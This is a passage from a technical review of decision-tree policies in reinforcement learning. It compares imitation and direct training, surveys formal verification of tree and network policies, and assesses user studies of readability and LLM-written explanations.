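The original DQN agents also trained for longer, for a million episodes rather than the replication's million steps. An episode lasts about nine moves even when the pole falls almost immediately, so the original agents had roughly ten to 200 times as much experience. They also used a custom variant of DQN. In the replication, even ordinary DQN struggled to learn cart-pole without any tests, so the score of 53 is weak evidence about Iterative Bounding MDPs.

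The PPO result is harder to dismiss. Kohler and colleagues trained with PPO for 4 million steps, more than the original maximum of 3.2 million, and ordinary PPO quickly reached 200 on the same task. With the original penalty of −0.01 per test, the best average was 119. The score of 139 came from a version that rewarded each test with 0.01. However, the replication did not include CUSTARD with MFEC, the method that did best in 2021.

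### Direct training without hidden states

Kohler and colleagues advise researchers to focus on imitation or on "parametric" trees, whose structure is fixed before training. They call further attempts to overcome partial observability a bad research direction, because imitation already works well. They mention asymmetric methods with better theoretical guarantees, but these require resource-intensive estimates of how often each candidate policy visits each hidden state.

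This advice therefore doesn't apply to direct training in general. SYMPOL and DTPO also choose a tree by its return, but neither trains an agent to choose the tests as separate actions. The training algorithm adjusts the tests, and the whole tree receives the full state and outputs an action. Because no part of the state is hidden, the results on memoryless policies don't apply to these methods.

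These methods still face unstable training and local optima. Kohler and colleagues also object that users must choose the structure of a parametric tree in advance. This is true of SYMPOL but less so of DTPO, which fixes only the maximum number of leaves.

A similar choice arises in robotics, where a simulator can give a teacher information that the finished robot will lack. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) reports that copying such a teacher takes less computation than learning from the limited observations alone, but has well-documented failures. For trees, SYMPOL and DTPO offer a third option, because the tree can use every feature of the state and only its size is limited.

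### The comparison that would settle the matter

Existing comparisons give different results partly because they control for different factors. In the cart-pole replication, both kinds of tree had the same depth limit. The direct methods were tried with 48 combinations of settings for DQN and 24 for PPO, while the networks that the other trees imitated used a single standard setup. Imitation still performed better with less tuning, which strengthens the case against Iterative Bounding MDPs.

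SYMPOL's comparison with imitation comes closest to a fair test of gradient-trained trees. On four of the five control tasks, SYMPOL beat trees of similar size trained to imitate a neural network. Marton and colleagues trained both SYMPOL and the teacher networks with PPO and gave each method 60 tuning trials. But they chose the teacher with the highest return, not the one that produced the best tree. A slightly weaker network with simpler behaviour might have been a better teacher.

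DTPO's experiments show how much reporting choices can matter. Vos and Verwer tested a harder version of cart-pole in which the pole starts hanging down. With a limit of 16 leaves, VIPER had the higher mean return over three runs, 444 to DTPO's 414. In a separate experiment, they gave DTPO larger batches and reported the best of six runs for each method. DTPO then did better at 16 leaves and at every larger size up to 128. A developer who can train several times may care most about the best tree, but one who can train only once needs a reliable method.

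A decisive experiment would compare SYMPOL and DTPO with DAgger and VIPER at the same numbers of leaves, such as 8, 16 and 32. Every method would get the same number of tuning trials and the same total number of simulator steps, including those used to train the teacher. Settings would be chosen by the tree's return, not the teacher's. The imitation methods would copy both DQN and PPO teachers, so that the result would not depend on one weak teacher. The published results would include the return from every run.

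Some of the tasks should be small enough for OMDT or dtPaynt to compute the best tree of each size. If direct training found that tree and imitation did not, even with a strong teacher and careful tuning, the case against imitation would be much stronger. If neither found it, the main problem would be the search for small trees, which a better training objective alone would not solve.

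## What a proof about a tree policy establishes

A verifier can check a tree in the same way whether it came from imitation or direct training, because the check needs only the finished tree, a model of the environment and a precise statement of what must not happen. A proof covers every state in a stated range, not just those that come up in a simulator test. Storm produces such proofs for finite models by listing the states, but in continuous tasks such as cart-pole, a verifier has to check whole regions of states at once.

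### From leaves to constraints

Each leaf of an axis-aligned tree covers a box, a region where every feature lies between two limits. If each action changes the state linearly, a solver can treat the tree and the environment together as a short list of linear cases.

A made-up controller for a single number x shows how this works. If x is at most 0, the controller adds 0.3, and otherwise it subtracts 0.2. One step is then

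$$(x_t \le 0 \text{ and } x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.3) \quad\text{or}\quad (x_t > 0 \text{ and } x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.2)$$

Suppose that x starts between −0.1 and 0.1 and must never exceed 0.35. To check ten steps, a verifier writes the condition linking one state to the next ten times, once for each step. It adds the starting range and the condition that x exceeds 0.35 at some point, then passes all of these conditions to an SMT solver. Any numbers that satisfy them describe a failing run, called a counterexample. If the solver shows that no such numbers exist, the controller is safe for ten steps.

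The solver can also prove that x stays within a range for all time by checking only one step. Whenever x is above −0.2 and at most 0.3, the next x is also in that range. The starting values lie inside it, so x can never leave. Such a range is called an invariant, and finding one is often the hard part of a proof.

### Robustness, correctness and stability

Bastani and colleagues checked three kinds of property on trees from VIPER. The simplest is robustness, which is how far the features of a state can change before the tree's action changes. The verifier computes the distance from the state to the box of each leaf with a different action, and takes the smallest. For example, suppose the state is (2, 5) and a box contains states whose first feature is above 3 and whose second is at most 4.5. The features must move by 1 and 0.5 to reach the box, so its distance is the larger of the two, 1.

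For the 769-node Pong tree, this took just under 2.9 seconds per state, and the distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. Bastani and colleagues also trained a network on the same seven features and checked the same five states with Reluplex, a network verifier from 2017. Four checks took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth had not finished after an hour. Reluplex found the distance only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. But robustness doesn't mean that the action is right, since a tree that always moves the paddle up is perfectly robust and still loses the game.

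Proving correctness requires a model of the game, and none was available for Atari Pong. The proof therefore covers a toy version in which a ball bounces around a frictionless box and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. It works like an invariant. If every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, the same argument applies again after each return, so the player never loses.

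VIPER's 31-node tree had a perfect score in 50 test games, but the SMT solver Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. The original network did not have this fault, although Bastani and colleagues could not rule out others. They found the region where the tree acted badly and added a test at the root that chooses a safer action there. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also worked. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

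The cart-pole result is much weaker. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that a three-node tree keeps the pole up for ten steps from any start with all four features within 0.05 of zero. At the usual 0.02 seconds per step, ten steps last a fifth of a second. In the standard task, even a policy that always pushes the same way keeps the pole up for about nine steps. The proof also uses a linear approximation of the true equations of motion and does not account for the error, so strictly it applies to a slightly different system.

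Stability means that the system returns to its target and settles there. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and always decreasing as the system moves. Neither the cart-pole tree nor its network was stable, because the reward requires only that the pole doesn't fall. Bastani and colleagues therefore copied a classical controller into another three-node tree, with linear formulas in the leaves. They proved in 3.9 seconds that this tree is stable for all states with every feature within 0.03 of zero, again using an approximation of the dynamics. This region makes up about 13 percent of the volume of the usual starting range. The proof covers only the linear formula in the leaf that contains the upright position.

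### Network verifiers since Reluplex

The Reluplex timings no longer show what network verifiers can do. The annual competition for these tools had eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and ranked 13 tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). One benchmark has 186 questions about aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. The original Reluplex checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished, whereas the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per question.

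Other benchmarks use much larger models or are closer to control problems. One uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Another covers nine control tasks with two to six state features, where the verifier must check whether a safety certificate holds throughout a bounded state space, given the controller and the dynamics. A third concerns the stability of a neural controller for a simulated quadrotor. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues knew of no way to verify the stability of a neural policy except by checking a fine grid of states.

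The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It ran out of time on 5 percent of 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers, even with 1,000 seconds for each question. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. A proof therefore depends on the verifier's code being correct. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

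The need to check a small controller's robustness is thus no longer a strong reason to replace a network with a tree. The case for trees is stronger when a proof has to cover many steps of the policy's behavior. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that guarantees become harder to provide as policies grow larger and more expressive.

### No method works for every tree

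Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, prove that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every tree, whether the system eventually reaches its goal safely. The problem is undecidable even if the environment only adds the action to the state.

The proof turns a computer program into a tree. The program has two counters and a few kinds of instruction, such as "add 1 to a counter" and "jump if a counter is zero". Three state features store the two counters and the number of the current instruction. The tree tests the third feature to find the current instruction, and the action at the leaf updates the features as that instruction requires. Suppose instruction 3 is "jump to instruction 7 if the first counter is zero". The tree tests that counter and chooses an action that adds 4 to the instruction number if the counter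 is zero and 1 otherwise. The system reaches its goal exactly when the program stops, and no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it stops.

With a time limit, the problem becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. No known algorithm solves all such problems quickly. The theorem covers time limits exponentially larger than the length of the problem description, so it doesn't show that verifying ten or 200 steps must be hard. But a region of states can split at every step, so a verifier that tracks each piece separately may have ℓᵏ pieces after k steps with a tree of ℓ leaves.

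These results mean that practical tools must sometimes give up, set a time limit or return "unsafe" for a policy that is safe. Verification can still be useful, just as people can prove that particular programs stop despite the halting problem.

### Following a region through time

A check at each decision step can also miss accidents between steps. A drone may leave its permitted corridor just after one decision and be back inside before the next. Schilling and colleagues developed the first method that verifies a tree policy in continuous time. It follows a whole set of states:

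1. Start with the set of all possible initial states.
2. Find the leaves that this set touches, and cut the set along the thresholds between them.
3. Move each piece forward under its leaf's action, and enclose everywhere it could go, including between decisions.
4. Repeat with the new pieces until the time limit.

The policy is safe if the enclosures, which are slightly larger than the true sets of reachable states, never touch a forbidden region. An enclosure that touches one does not by itself prove the policy unsafe, because the true set inside it may not touch the region. If every new piece lies inside sets that the method has already explored, no new states can appear and the proof holds for unlimited time.

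| System | Nodes in the tree | Time | Proved result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 177 | 84 s | Stays in its corridor and reaches the end |
| Cart-pole | 5 | 15 s | The pole stays nearly upright forever |
| Acrobot (a two-part pendulum) | 7 and 9 | 101 and 113 s | The free end reaches the target height |
| Mountain car | 9 | 7 s | Reaches the top within 132 steps |

The paper's text gives longer times for some runs, up to 6.5 minutes for the quadrotor. Using a tree made verification much faster, but a proof was possible without one. An earlier team had already verified the neural network that the quadrotor tree imitates, though it had to divide the starting states into 16 parts, which took 10 to 59 minutes each.

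The cart-pole proof shows why it matters exactly which property is proved. The tree tests only the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the method found a closed set for those two features alone. The proof therefore shows that the pole stays up forever, but not that the cart stays on its track, which the standard task also requires.

Schilling and colleagues found that the number of nodes in a tree matters less for verification than how often a set of states straddles a threshold. Two nearly identical states on opposite sides of a threshold can receive opposite actions, whereas the output of a typical neural controller changes smoothly. Each time the method splits a set at a threshold, it has more pieces to track and its enclosures become less accurate. The method could not verify a harder cart-pole task in which the pole starts hanging down.

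### Failures after the tenth step

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) followed boxes of states through the standard cart-pole task for much longer than ten steps. They selected three VIPER trees and three SYMPOL trees, all with nearly perfect returns. All six passed the ten-step check, but none passed a 200-step check. The verifier could guarantee only 27 steps for one of them.

Some of these failures could have come from the slightly oversized boxes, so they also looked for real failing runs and found some for two of the VIPER trees. One failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. At that rate, a test of 1,000 episodes has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of catching the fault. That may be rare enough to ignore in a game, but not in a machine that starts up millions of times or that someone may deliberately put in a bad starting state.

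König and colleagues also used the counterexamples for training. They traced each failing region back to earlier states, started half of the new training episodes there, and verified the tree again. On cart-pole, the average number of verified steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same procedure without counterexamples reached at least 85.2. The mean return fell from 496 to 423, possibly because the new episodes ended at step 200 while the return counts up to 500 steps. No tree passed verification for all 200 steps, and the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs.

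The results were better on mountain car with continuous actions. None of the original trees reached the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. After up to five rounds, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably did, compared with 46 when training without counterexamples. Most of the gain therefore came from further training and repeated checking, and the counterexamples made success somewhat more likely.

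### Ensembles of trees

A single tree may be too weak for a hard task. An ensemble adds up the scores that several trees give each action and takes the action with the highest total. An ensemble is harder to verify than a single tree because its choice depends on one leaf from every tree. Ten trees with 16 leaves each have about a trillion combinations of leaves, although many are impossible because the leaves' boxes don't overlap.

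Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, group states by which yes-or-no statements are true of them, instead of following boxes. In one of their tasks, aircraft parts wait in storage racks, a state is unsafe if every rack is full, and one statement might be "the first rack is empty". The verifier draws an arrow from one group to another if the policy can lead from at least one state in the first to a state in the second. If no path of arrows leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe. Otherwise, the verifier checks whether a real run can follow the path and, if not, adds statements to split the groups.

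For each possible arrow, Jain and colleagues send a question about the ensemble to Veritas, a solver built for tree ensembles. Veritas accepts only limits on single features, so the researchers express more complicated conditions as extra trees that subtract a large score from the action whenever a condition fails. Except on the smallest problems, Veritas was at least ten times as fast as general solvers.

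The ensembles usually matched their neural teachers in performance and were often orders of magnitude faster to verify. In several cases the verifier proved an ensemble safe, sometimes within seconds, but could not determine in 12 hours whether the teacher was safe. The comparison used one family of methods with a network solver from 2019, so newer tools might narrow the gap. The ensembles had up to 30 trees with depths of up to 15, so many of them are too large for a person to read.

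A proof that a tree policy is safe or unsafe may not hold for the neural network it was trained to copy. In one case, a wheeled robot's neural policy drives into a wall, but the ensembles trained to copy it were safe because they turned at the last step, when the network drove forward. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence. In toy Pong, the tree could lose a ball that its network saved.

### How much a proof about the tree says about the teacher

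High fidelity might seem to carry a proof from the tree to its teacher, but it has to be extremely high. Start both policies in the same state and use the same random numbers for the environment in both runs. The runs stay identical until the tree reaches a state where the teacher would act differently. If the probability that the tree is in such a state at step t is d_t, then

$$P(\text{the runs separate within } T \text{ steps}) \;\le\; d_0 + d_1 + \dots + d_{T-1} \;=\; T\,d$$

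where d is the average rate of disagreement over the states the tree visits. The same argument works with the states the teacher visits. As long as the runs are identical, either both crash or neither does, so their crash probabilities differ by at most Td.

For a fidelity of 97.9 percent and 200 steps, Td is 0.021 × 200 = 4.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is uninformative. For the bound to guarantee a difference of at most 1 percent, d must be at most 0.01/200 = 0.00005, which is one disagreement in 20,000 states. The bound is pessimistic because it treats every disagreement as a possible crash. But at 97.9 percent fidelity, about 99 percent of 200-step runs would contain at least one disagreement if disagreements occurred independently.

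Testing whole runs is more efficient than estimating d. If the teacher agrees with the tree at every step of 299 independent runs, a developer can be 95 percent confident that the two disagree in less than 1 percent of runs. But 299 crash-free runs of the teacher alone would give the same confidence that it crashes in less than 1 percent of runs. Once the argument depends on sampling, the proof about the tree therefore adds little to direct testing of the teacher.

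### A proof for simulated drones

Farooq and Iqbal (2026) faced this gap in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. In their simulation, five drones move around a 20 × 20 grid, send each other messages, and try to capture three targets within 200 steps. They copied the drones' networks into trees of depth 15, each with about 1,800 tests. The trees' fidelity on held-out states was 97.9 percent with specially designed features and 78.2 percent with raw observations.

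They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that computes probabilities in the same way as Storm. The model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five for safety. It missed the other two because the drones did not capture all the targets often enough and did not divide up their roles as clearly as required.

Farooq and Iqbal derive the bound of 4.2 and call it vacuous, so they ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes to compare them with the model:

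| Outcome | Model of the trees | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the area | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Keeping a safe distance | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Capturing at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Capturing all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The three safety figures agree to within 0.6 percentage points, while two of the others differ by about 4. Farooq and Iqbal explain that only 7 percent of the disagreements occurred close to another drone. This makes the close agreement on collisions plausible, but it doesn't give a useful bound. Counting only those disagreements still gives a bound of 0.07 × 4.2, or about 29 percent, and leaves out wrong moves far from other drones, which can also lead to a collision later. With five drones, any of which may deviate, the full bound could be up to five times as large.

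The model is also approximate for reasons unrelated to fidelity. A joint model of five drones would be too large, so PRISM checks them in pairs and adds up the collision probabilities. Adding them can only overestimate the chance of any collision, but each pair's probability depends on how the other drones behave, which Farooq and Iqbal estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. The model also replaces some of each tree's actions with random ones to imitate its errors. Farooq and Iqbal state that the result is not formally conservative, meaning that the true risk could be higher than the calculated one. The evidence that drones controlled by the networks rarely collide therefore comes from the simulation, while the model adds a second estimate and a way to examine the trees.

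### Deploying the tree or querying the network

The most direct way to close the gap is to let the tree control the system. The proof then covers the policy in use, and the teacher's behaviour no longer matters. A developer can also repair a tree by hand and verify it again, as with toy Pong. The drawback is that the tree may achieve a lower return than the teacher. As with model-checked trees, the proof holds only for the dynamics and starting states it assumes. It also assumes the features are correct, so if a camera system supplies the ball's position, the proof does not cover errors in that position.

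If the environment has a finite model, a developer can instead keep the network and verify it exactly without analysing its internal structure. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that does this with Storm. The tool begins in the starting state, runs the network to get its action, and adds only the states to which that action can lead. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The result is a Markov chain, a model with probabilities but no choices, and Storm can compute the chance of any event in it. In the four-cell world, an agent that starts in the upper left and goes right, then down, produces a chain with only three cells.

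The chain can be much smaller than the full model. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) points out that this can make a policy checkable even when the full model is too large to check. Checking the full model would give the best and worst results that any policy could achieve, not the result of the trained policy.

COOL-MC's original method can give wrong results for policies that act at random. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) explains that this method follows only the most probable action in each state. Suppose that a policy chooses a safe action with probability 0.9 and a fatal one with probability 0.1 at each of ten steps. The original method would report no risk, although 65 percent of runs would end in a fatal action. The paper's method includes every action with its probability, which gives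 the correct figure but produces a larger Markov chain.

When the reachable states fit in memory, querying the network in each one is better than proving something about a tree that copies it, because the answer is exact and doesn't depend on how faithful the copy is. A tree is then useful mainly for reading and repairing the policy. When states are continuous, a developer can't query the network in every state and has to choose between a tree that is easier to verify and a network that may perform better.

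Farooq and Iqbal used trees partly because COOL-MC handles only one agent. If those trees flew the drones instead of the networks, disagreement between the two would no longer matter, but the approximations about neighbouring drones would remain. Without the random errors that the model adds, the calculated collision risk is 0.25 percent, and the trees would capture all three targets in about 44 percent of missions, compared with 48 percent for the networks.

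## How large a tree people can read and use to predict behaviour

If a program can verify the network itself, the main remaining reason to use a tree is that people can read it. A reader might follow one path to find the action in a given state, or understand the whole tree well enough to describe the agent's strategy. Predicting the agent's behaviour over many steps also requires knowing how each action changes the state, which the tree does not show.

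For example, the four-cell tree goes right if x is at most 1 and left otherwise. Anyone can find its action in any cell, but only someone who knows where each move leads can see that an agent in the upper row never reaches the goal. This takes a moment's thought in a tree with two leaves, but finding a similar fault in VIPER's 31-node tree for toy Pong required a solver.

### Following one path

Silva and colleagues asked 15 people to work out by hand what three cart-pole policies would do. The policies were a rounded tree, a rule list (a tree in which one branch of every test leads straight to an action) and a small neural network. Each person traced each policy for five states, then rated how understandable and usable it was. People were faster with the tree and the rule list than with the network, and rated both higher.

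The researchers had made the network easier to trace by giving it on-off weights and removing its nonlinear steps. Participants who later saw the full network said they would have given up. The published analysis covers ratings and times, but not how many actions people predicted correctly. It therefore shows that a tree is easier to work through, but doesn't show that people know what the agent will do.

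*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports that people predicted more of an agent's actions correctly with a tree than with either of two text descriptions, when each answer was weighted by the person's confidence. But they rated one of the text descriptions as more useful than the tree, and people with little computing experience predicted better with that text. People's ratings of a format are therefore a poor guide to how well they understand it, and a format that suits programmers may not suit everyone else.

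In two studies from 2026, participants saw states from the Atari game MsPacman together with a decision tree and had to infer the tree's action. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and Qian and colleagues recruited 50 people. The researchers recorded accuracy, response time and trust. Each study used a single tree, with no smaller tree or other format for comparison, so even perfect accuracy would show only that people can follow that particular tree.

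People who answer correctly in such a study have also predicted the tree's action, which may differ from the action of the network it was made from. Qian and Zhao made a tree for another game, RoadRunner, that scored slightly better than its network but took the same action in only 54.7 percent of states. Someone who predicted that tree's actions perfectly would be wrong about the network's almost half the time.

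### Studies of classifiers

Other research covers trees that classify or predict things, such as house prices. It is relevant to whether people can follow a path through a tree, but these trees don't produce a sequence of actions for people to predict.

In interviews reported in *EUCA* (2021), some people with no technical background called the decision tree the most logical kind of explanation, while others did not understand one with only two features and two layers. One participant wanted the diagram to mark the branch that applied to their own house. A display for a policy could similarly highlight the path for the current state.

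*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested 200 people on information that explanations specified and information they did not specify. People were more often wrong about the unspecified information when the model was a decision tree than when it was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. Someone reading a decision-tree policy could make the same kind of mistake, such as assuming that a feature missing from one path never affects the agent.

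*Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites a suggested limit of five to nine conditions in an explanation that people can understand, and notes that explanations from deep CART trees go well beyond it. The limit applies much more to the length of a path than to the size of a tree.

A tree can also be too small for a reader to learn much from it. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) compares two trees that classify mushrooms. One tests only whether the mushroom has no odour. The other needs about six tests on average, but a reader can see which combinations of features lead to each answer. The paper argues that the larger tree is more useful, though it did not test this on readers. The hillside robot's five-node tree has a similar weakness, since it does not show that the route risks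 hitting an obstacle.

### Measuring readability without readers

User studies are slow and expensive, so in their 2025 evaluation Kohler and colleagues scored the readability of the copied trees, linear policies and small networks by computer. They first "unfolded" each policy, rewriting it as a plain Python program with every calculation written out in order. They then measured how long the program takes to choose one action, as a proxy for the effort of following a path, and its size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole program.

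Unfolding was necessary because, without it, policies of the same kind received almost the same score even when one had far more parameters than another.

The ranking of policies depended on the measure. Trees were faster than networks because choosing an action uses only one path, but by size a network could do better than a tree with a similar number of parameters, which fits Lipton's view of deep trees. The kind of policy that best balanced reward and readability varied by task. It was a small network on lunar lander and a tree on Pong. The number of state features was the best predictor of both measures. No copy of any kind solved the game Seaquest, which has 180 features.

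Both measures can miss what makes a policy understandable. One of Kohler and colleagues' linear policies drives a car up a mountain by computing three weighted sums, such as

$$0.969 \times \text{position} - 30.830 \times \text{velocity} + 0.575$$

and taking the action with the highest result. A computer does this almost instantly, and a person with a calculator could do it too, but the strategy is hard to see. SYMPOL's tree for a similar task mostly follows the rule "push left when moving left and right when moving right". Size in bytes can even point the wrong way. In the Python program, velocity appears as "s[1]", and replacing this with the word "velocity" would make the program longer but easier to read.

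Kohler and colleagues defend the measures by pointing out that they lead to the same conclusions as earlier user studies, and that networks with worse scores took longer to verify. But those user studies tested classifiers rather than policies, and verification time, like the measures themselves, reflects how a computer handles a policy rather than how well a person can read it.

They also point out that an operator may have to reread a policy at every step. Checking each action of a depth-5 tree in a 200-step episode could take 1,000 comparisons. The trade-offs with reward stayed the same when they added up computing time over whole episodes. That total still excludes the work of predicting the next state, which a person has to do to foresee the agent's behaviour instead of checking it afterwards.

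### Pruning large trees

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* uses the number of leaves as its measure of readability. It starts from its copied trees of up to 1,024 leaves and removes as many leaves as possible. These are the average rewards before pruning for five of the ten tasks:

| Task | Network | Unpruned tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |
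| Lunar lander (continuous actions) | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2D | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On the two simulated robots, the trees received about half as much reward as the networks, even with far more leaves than anyone could read. The paper suggests that the limit of 1,024 leaves was too low for these tasks, so pruning is unlikely to produce a readable tree that performs well on them.

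On lunar lander with discrete actions, the tree did much better than its teacher. The paper attributes this to the teacher network overfitting and the simpler tree generalising better. If the PPO teacher sampled its actions during the test, removing that randomness may also have helped, as on the power grid.

The paper compares three ways to prune a tree. The first limits its depth. The second removes splits below any node where nearly all the training examples have the same action. The third runs the tree, counts how often the agent visits each node, and removes the least visited nodes in batches. A rarely visited node may handle a critical state, so this method measures the return after removing each batch. If the return has fallen too far, the method restores the batch, splits it in half and tries each half separately. All three methods also merge neighbouring leaves that have the same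 action.

On most tasks, all three methods could shrink the tree with a gradual loss of return until they reached a certain size, after which the return fell sharply. The method that counts visits did best on most tasks. On cart-pole, it cut a tree from eight leaves to six without lowering the return. On lunar lander with continuous actions, it produced these trees, among others:

| Leaves | Average return |
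|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 |
| 126 | 163.5 |
| 121 | 136.8 |
| 33 | 194.1 |
| 32 | 206.4 |
| 31 | 168.2 |

The tree with 32 leaves reached the return of 200 that counts as solving this task, and it beat trees almost four times its size. Anyone who had stopped pruning at the first large drop in return would have missed it. But returns typically varied by 90 to 160 points around each average, so the differences between the trees with 33, 32 and 31 leaves may be partly due to chance.

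A tree with 32 leaves has 31 tests, which would fit on one page. A person might still be unable to predict the lander's behaviour from that page, and the paper calls for user studies to find out which measures match human understanding.

### A fault found by reading

Marton and colleagues give the best example of someone learning about an agent's strategy from a whole tree. They trained SYMPOL on DistShift, a small grid world where the agent must avoid lava and reach a goal. The goal is always in the top right corner during training, and the lava never moves. SYMPOL's tree averaged a return of 0.939, close to a neural network's 0.951, so the score didn't reveal a problem.

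Each test in the tree checks whether a particular object is on a particular square near the agent. Marton and colleagues could see from these tests that the agent followed the wall by keeping an empty square on its left, and that it avoided stepping into lava. In this room, following the wall happens to lead to the goal. The agent had learned a skill that worked in training but served a different aim from the intended one, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

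Marton and colleagues confirmed this by moving the goal and lava, after which the agent got stuck. Neural networks trained on the same room failed in the same way. When the researchers retrained SYMPOL with the goal and lava in random positions, the new tree recognised the goal, and its agent could reach it in the changed rooms.

This is good evidence that a readable tree can help with debugging, but the conditions were favourable. The readers were experts who had designed the method, and DistShift was built to test for this kind of failure. Moving the goal would also have exposed the fault in an unreadable network. The tree added the reason for the failure, which suggested both the test and the repair. The readers also needed to know the layout of the room to see why following the wall had worked.

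### Explaining paths with a language model

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use DAgger to copy an agent's policy into a decision tree and extract the path for the current state. They then give a language model the path, a description of the task and some examples, and ask it to explain the action in ordinary prose. Because the prompt contains only one path, the method also works with deep trees.

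They tested the method mainly on a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed hand-written strategies instead of learned ones, so the researchers knew the true reason for each action. One strategy was to explore every room before clearing any rubble, and another was to clear rubble as soon as it appeared.

In some states, the agent takes the same action whether it is exploring or clearing rubble and rescuing victims. The language model GPT-4 tended to identify the strategy in these states as clearing rubble and rescuing victims. When the agent was exploring, GPT-4 identified its strategy correctly in 90 percent of cases if given the path through the decision tree. It never did so if given a record of earlier states and actions instead, or no information about the agent's behaviour.

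Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict the agent's next action from its own explanation. For the two strategies, GPT-4 was right 80 to 95 percent of the time in five of six kinds of situation. In the sixth, where a rescuing agent was about to complete its immediate task, accuracy fell to 40 percent, compared with 75 percent when GPT-4 had the record of states and actions. For instance, the path contains the reasons for clearing a piece of rubble, but not for what the agent does afterwards. Each figure comes from only 20 cases, but the result fits the general problem that one path rarely contains enough information to predict the next step.

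The researchers then tested 29 people, all university students. Each participant watched part of a mission, predicted the agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The table shows how much higher the odds of a correct prediction were with the path-based explanations from the language model than with each alternative:

| Alternative | Odds of a correct prediction with path-based explanations |
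|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 times as high |
| Language-model explanation based on recorded states and actions | 14 times as high |
| The tree path itself, put into words by a template | 18 times as high |
| Explanation by a human expert | No significant difference |

The comparison with the template matters most for the claim that trees are readable. Participants who received the path itself had all the tests that led to the action, but they predicted the next action far less well than those who received the template. The odds ratios suggest that they did worse than with no explanation, although the study did not test that comparison. People may need help inferring what the agent is trying to do from a list of conditions.

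Language models create a new risk because their explanations can include false statements that participants could not reliably spot. Some participants liked an explanation as much as the correct one, or more, even though they knew it did not match the agent's strategy. The copied tree may also differ from the agent's policy, so a fluent explanation can describe the path through the tree accurately and still be wrong about the agent.

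People can also learn to anticipate an agent by working with it. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), 20 volunteers played the cooking game Overcooked with computer partners, including one controlled by a tree. The experiment tested how well the partners cooperate with people, which doesn't require anyone to read the tree.

### What the features mean

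In the search-and-rescue task, a test might check whether a room is still unexplored. In Qian and Zhao's MsPacman tree, the features are numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. One path chooses action 7 if feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. A reader can't learn from this path how the agent treats ghosts or food. Qian and Zhao hope to find more meaningful features with models that combine vision and language.

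Raw pixels would not solve the problem. The network that computes these features receives four images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. A pixel's brightness is precisely defined, but a test on it helps a reader only if the same kind of object always appears in that place. For their Atari experiments, Kohler and colleagues instead used a version of the games that supplies features of the objects on the screen. Their state for Pong has only 20 features.

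Features designed by people can make a tree smaller, and in Farooq and Iqbal's drone simulation they also raised its fidelity. But such features move some of the decision from the tree into the program that computes them. With a feature called "safest direction", a tree could steer MsPacman away from ghosts with very few tests, and almost anyone could read it. But to predict where the agent would go, a reader would have to understand how the program computes the safest direction.
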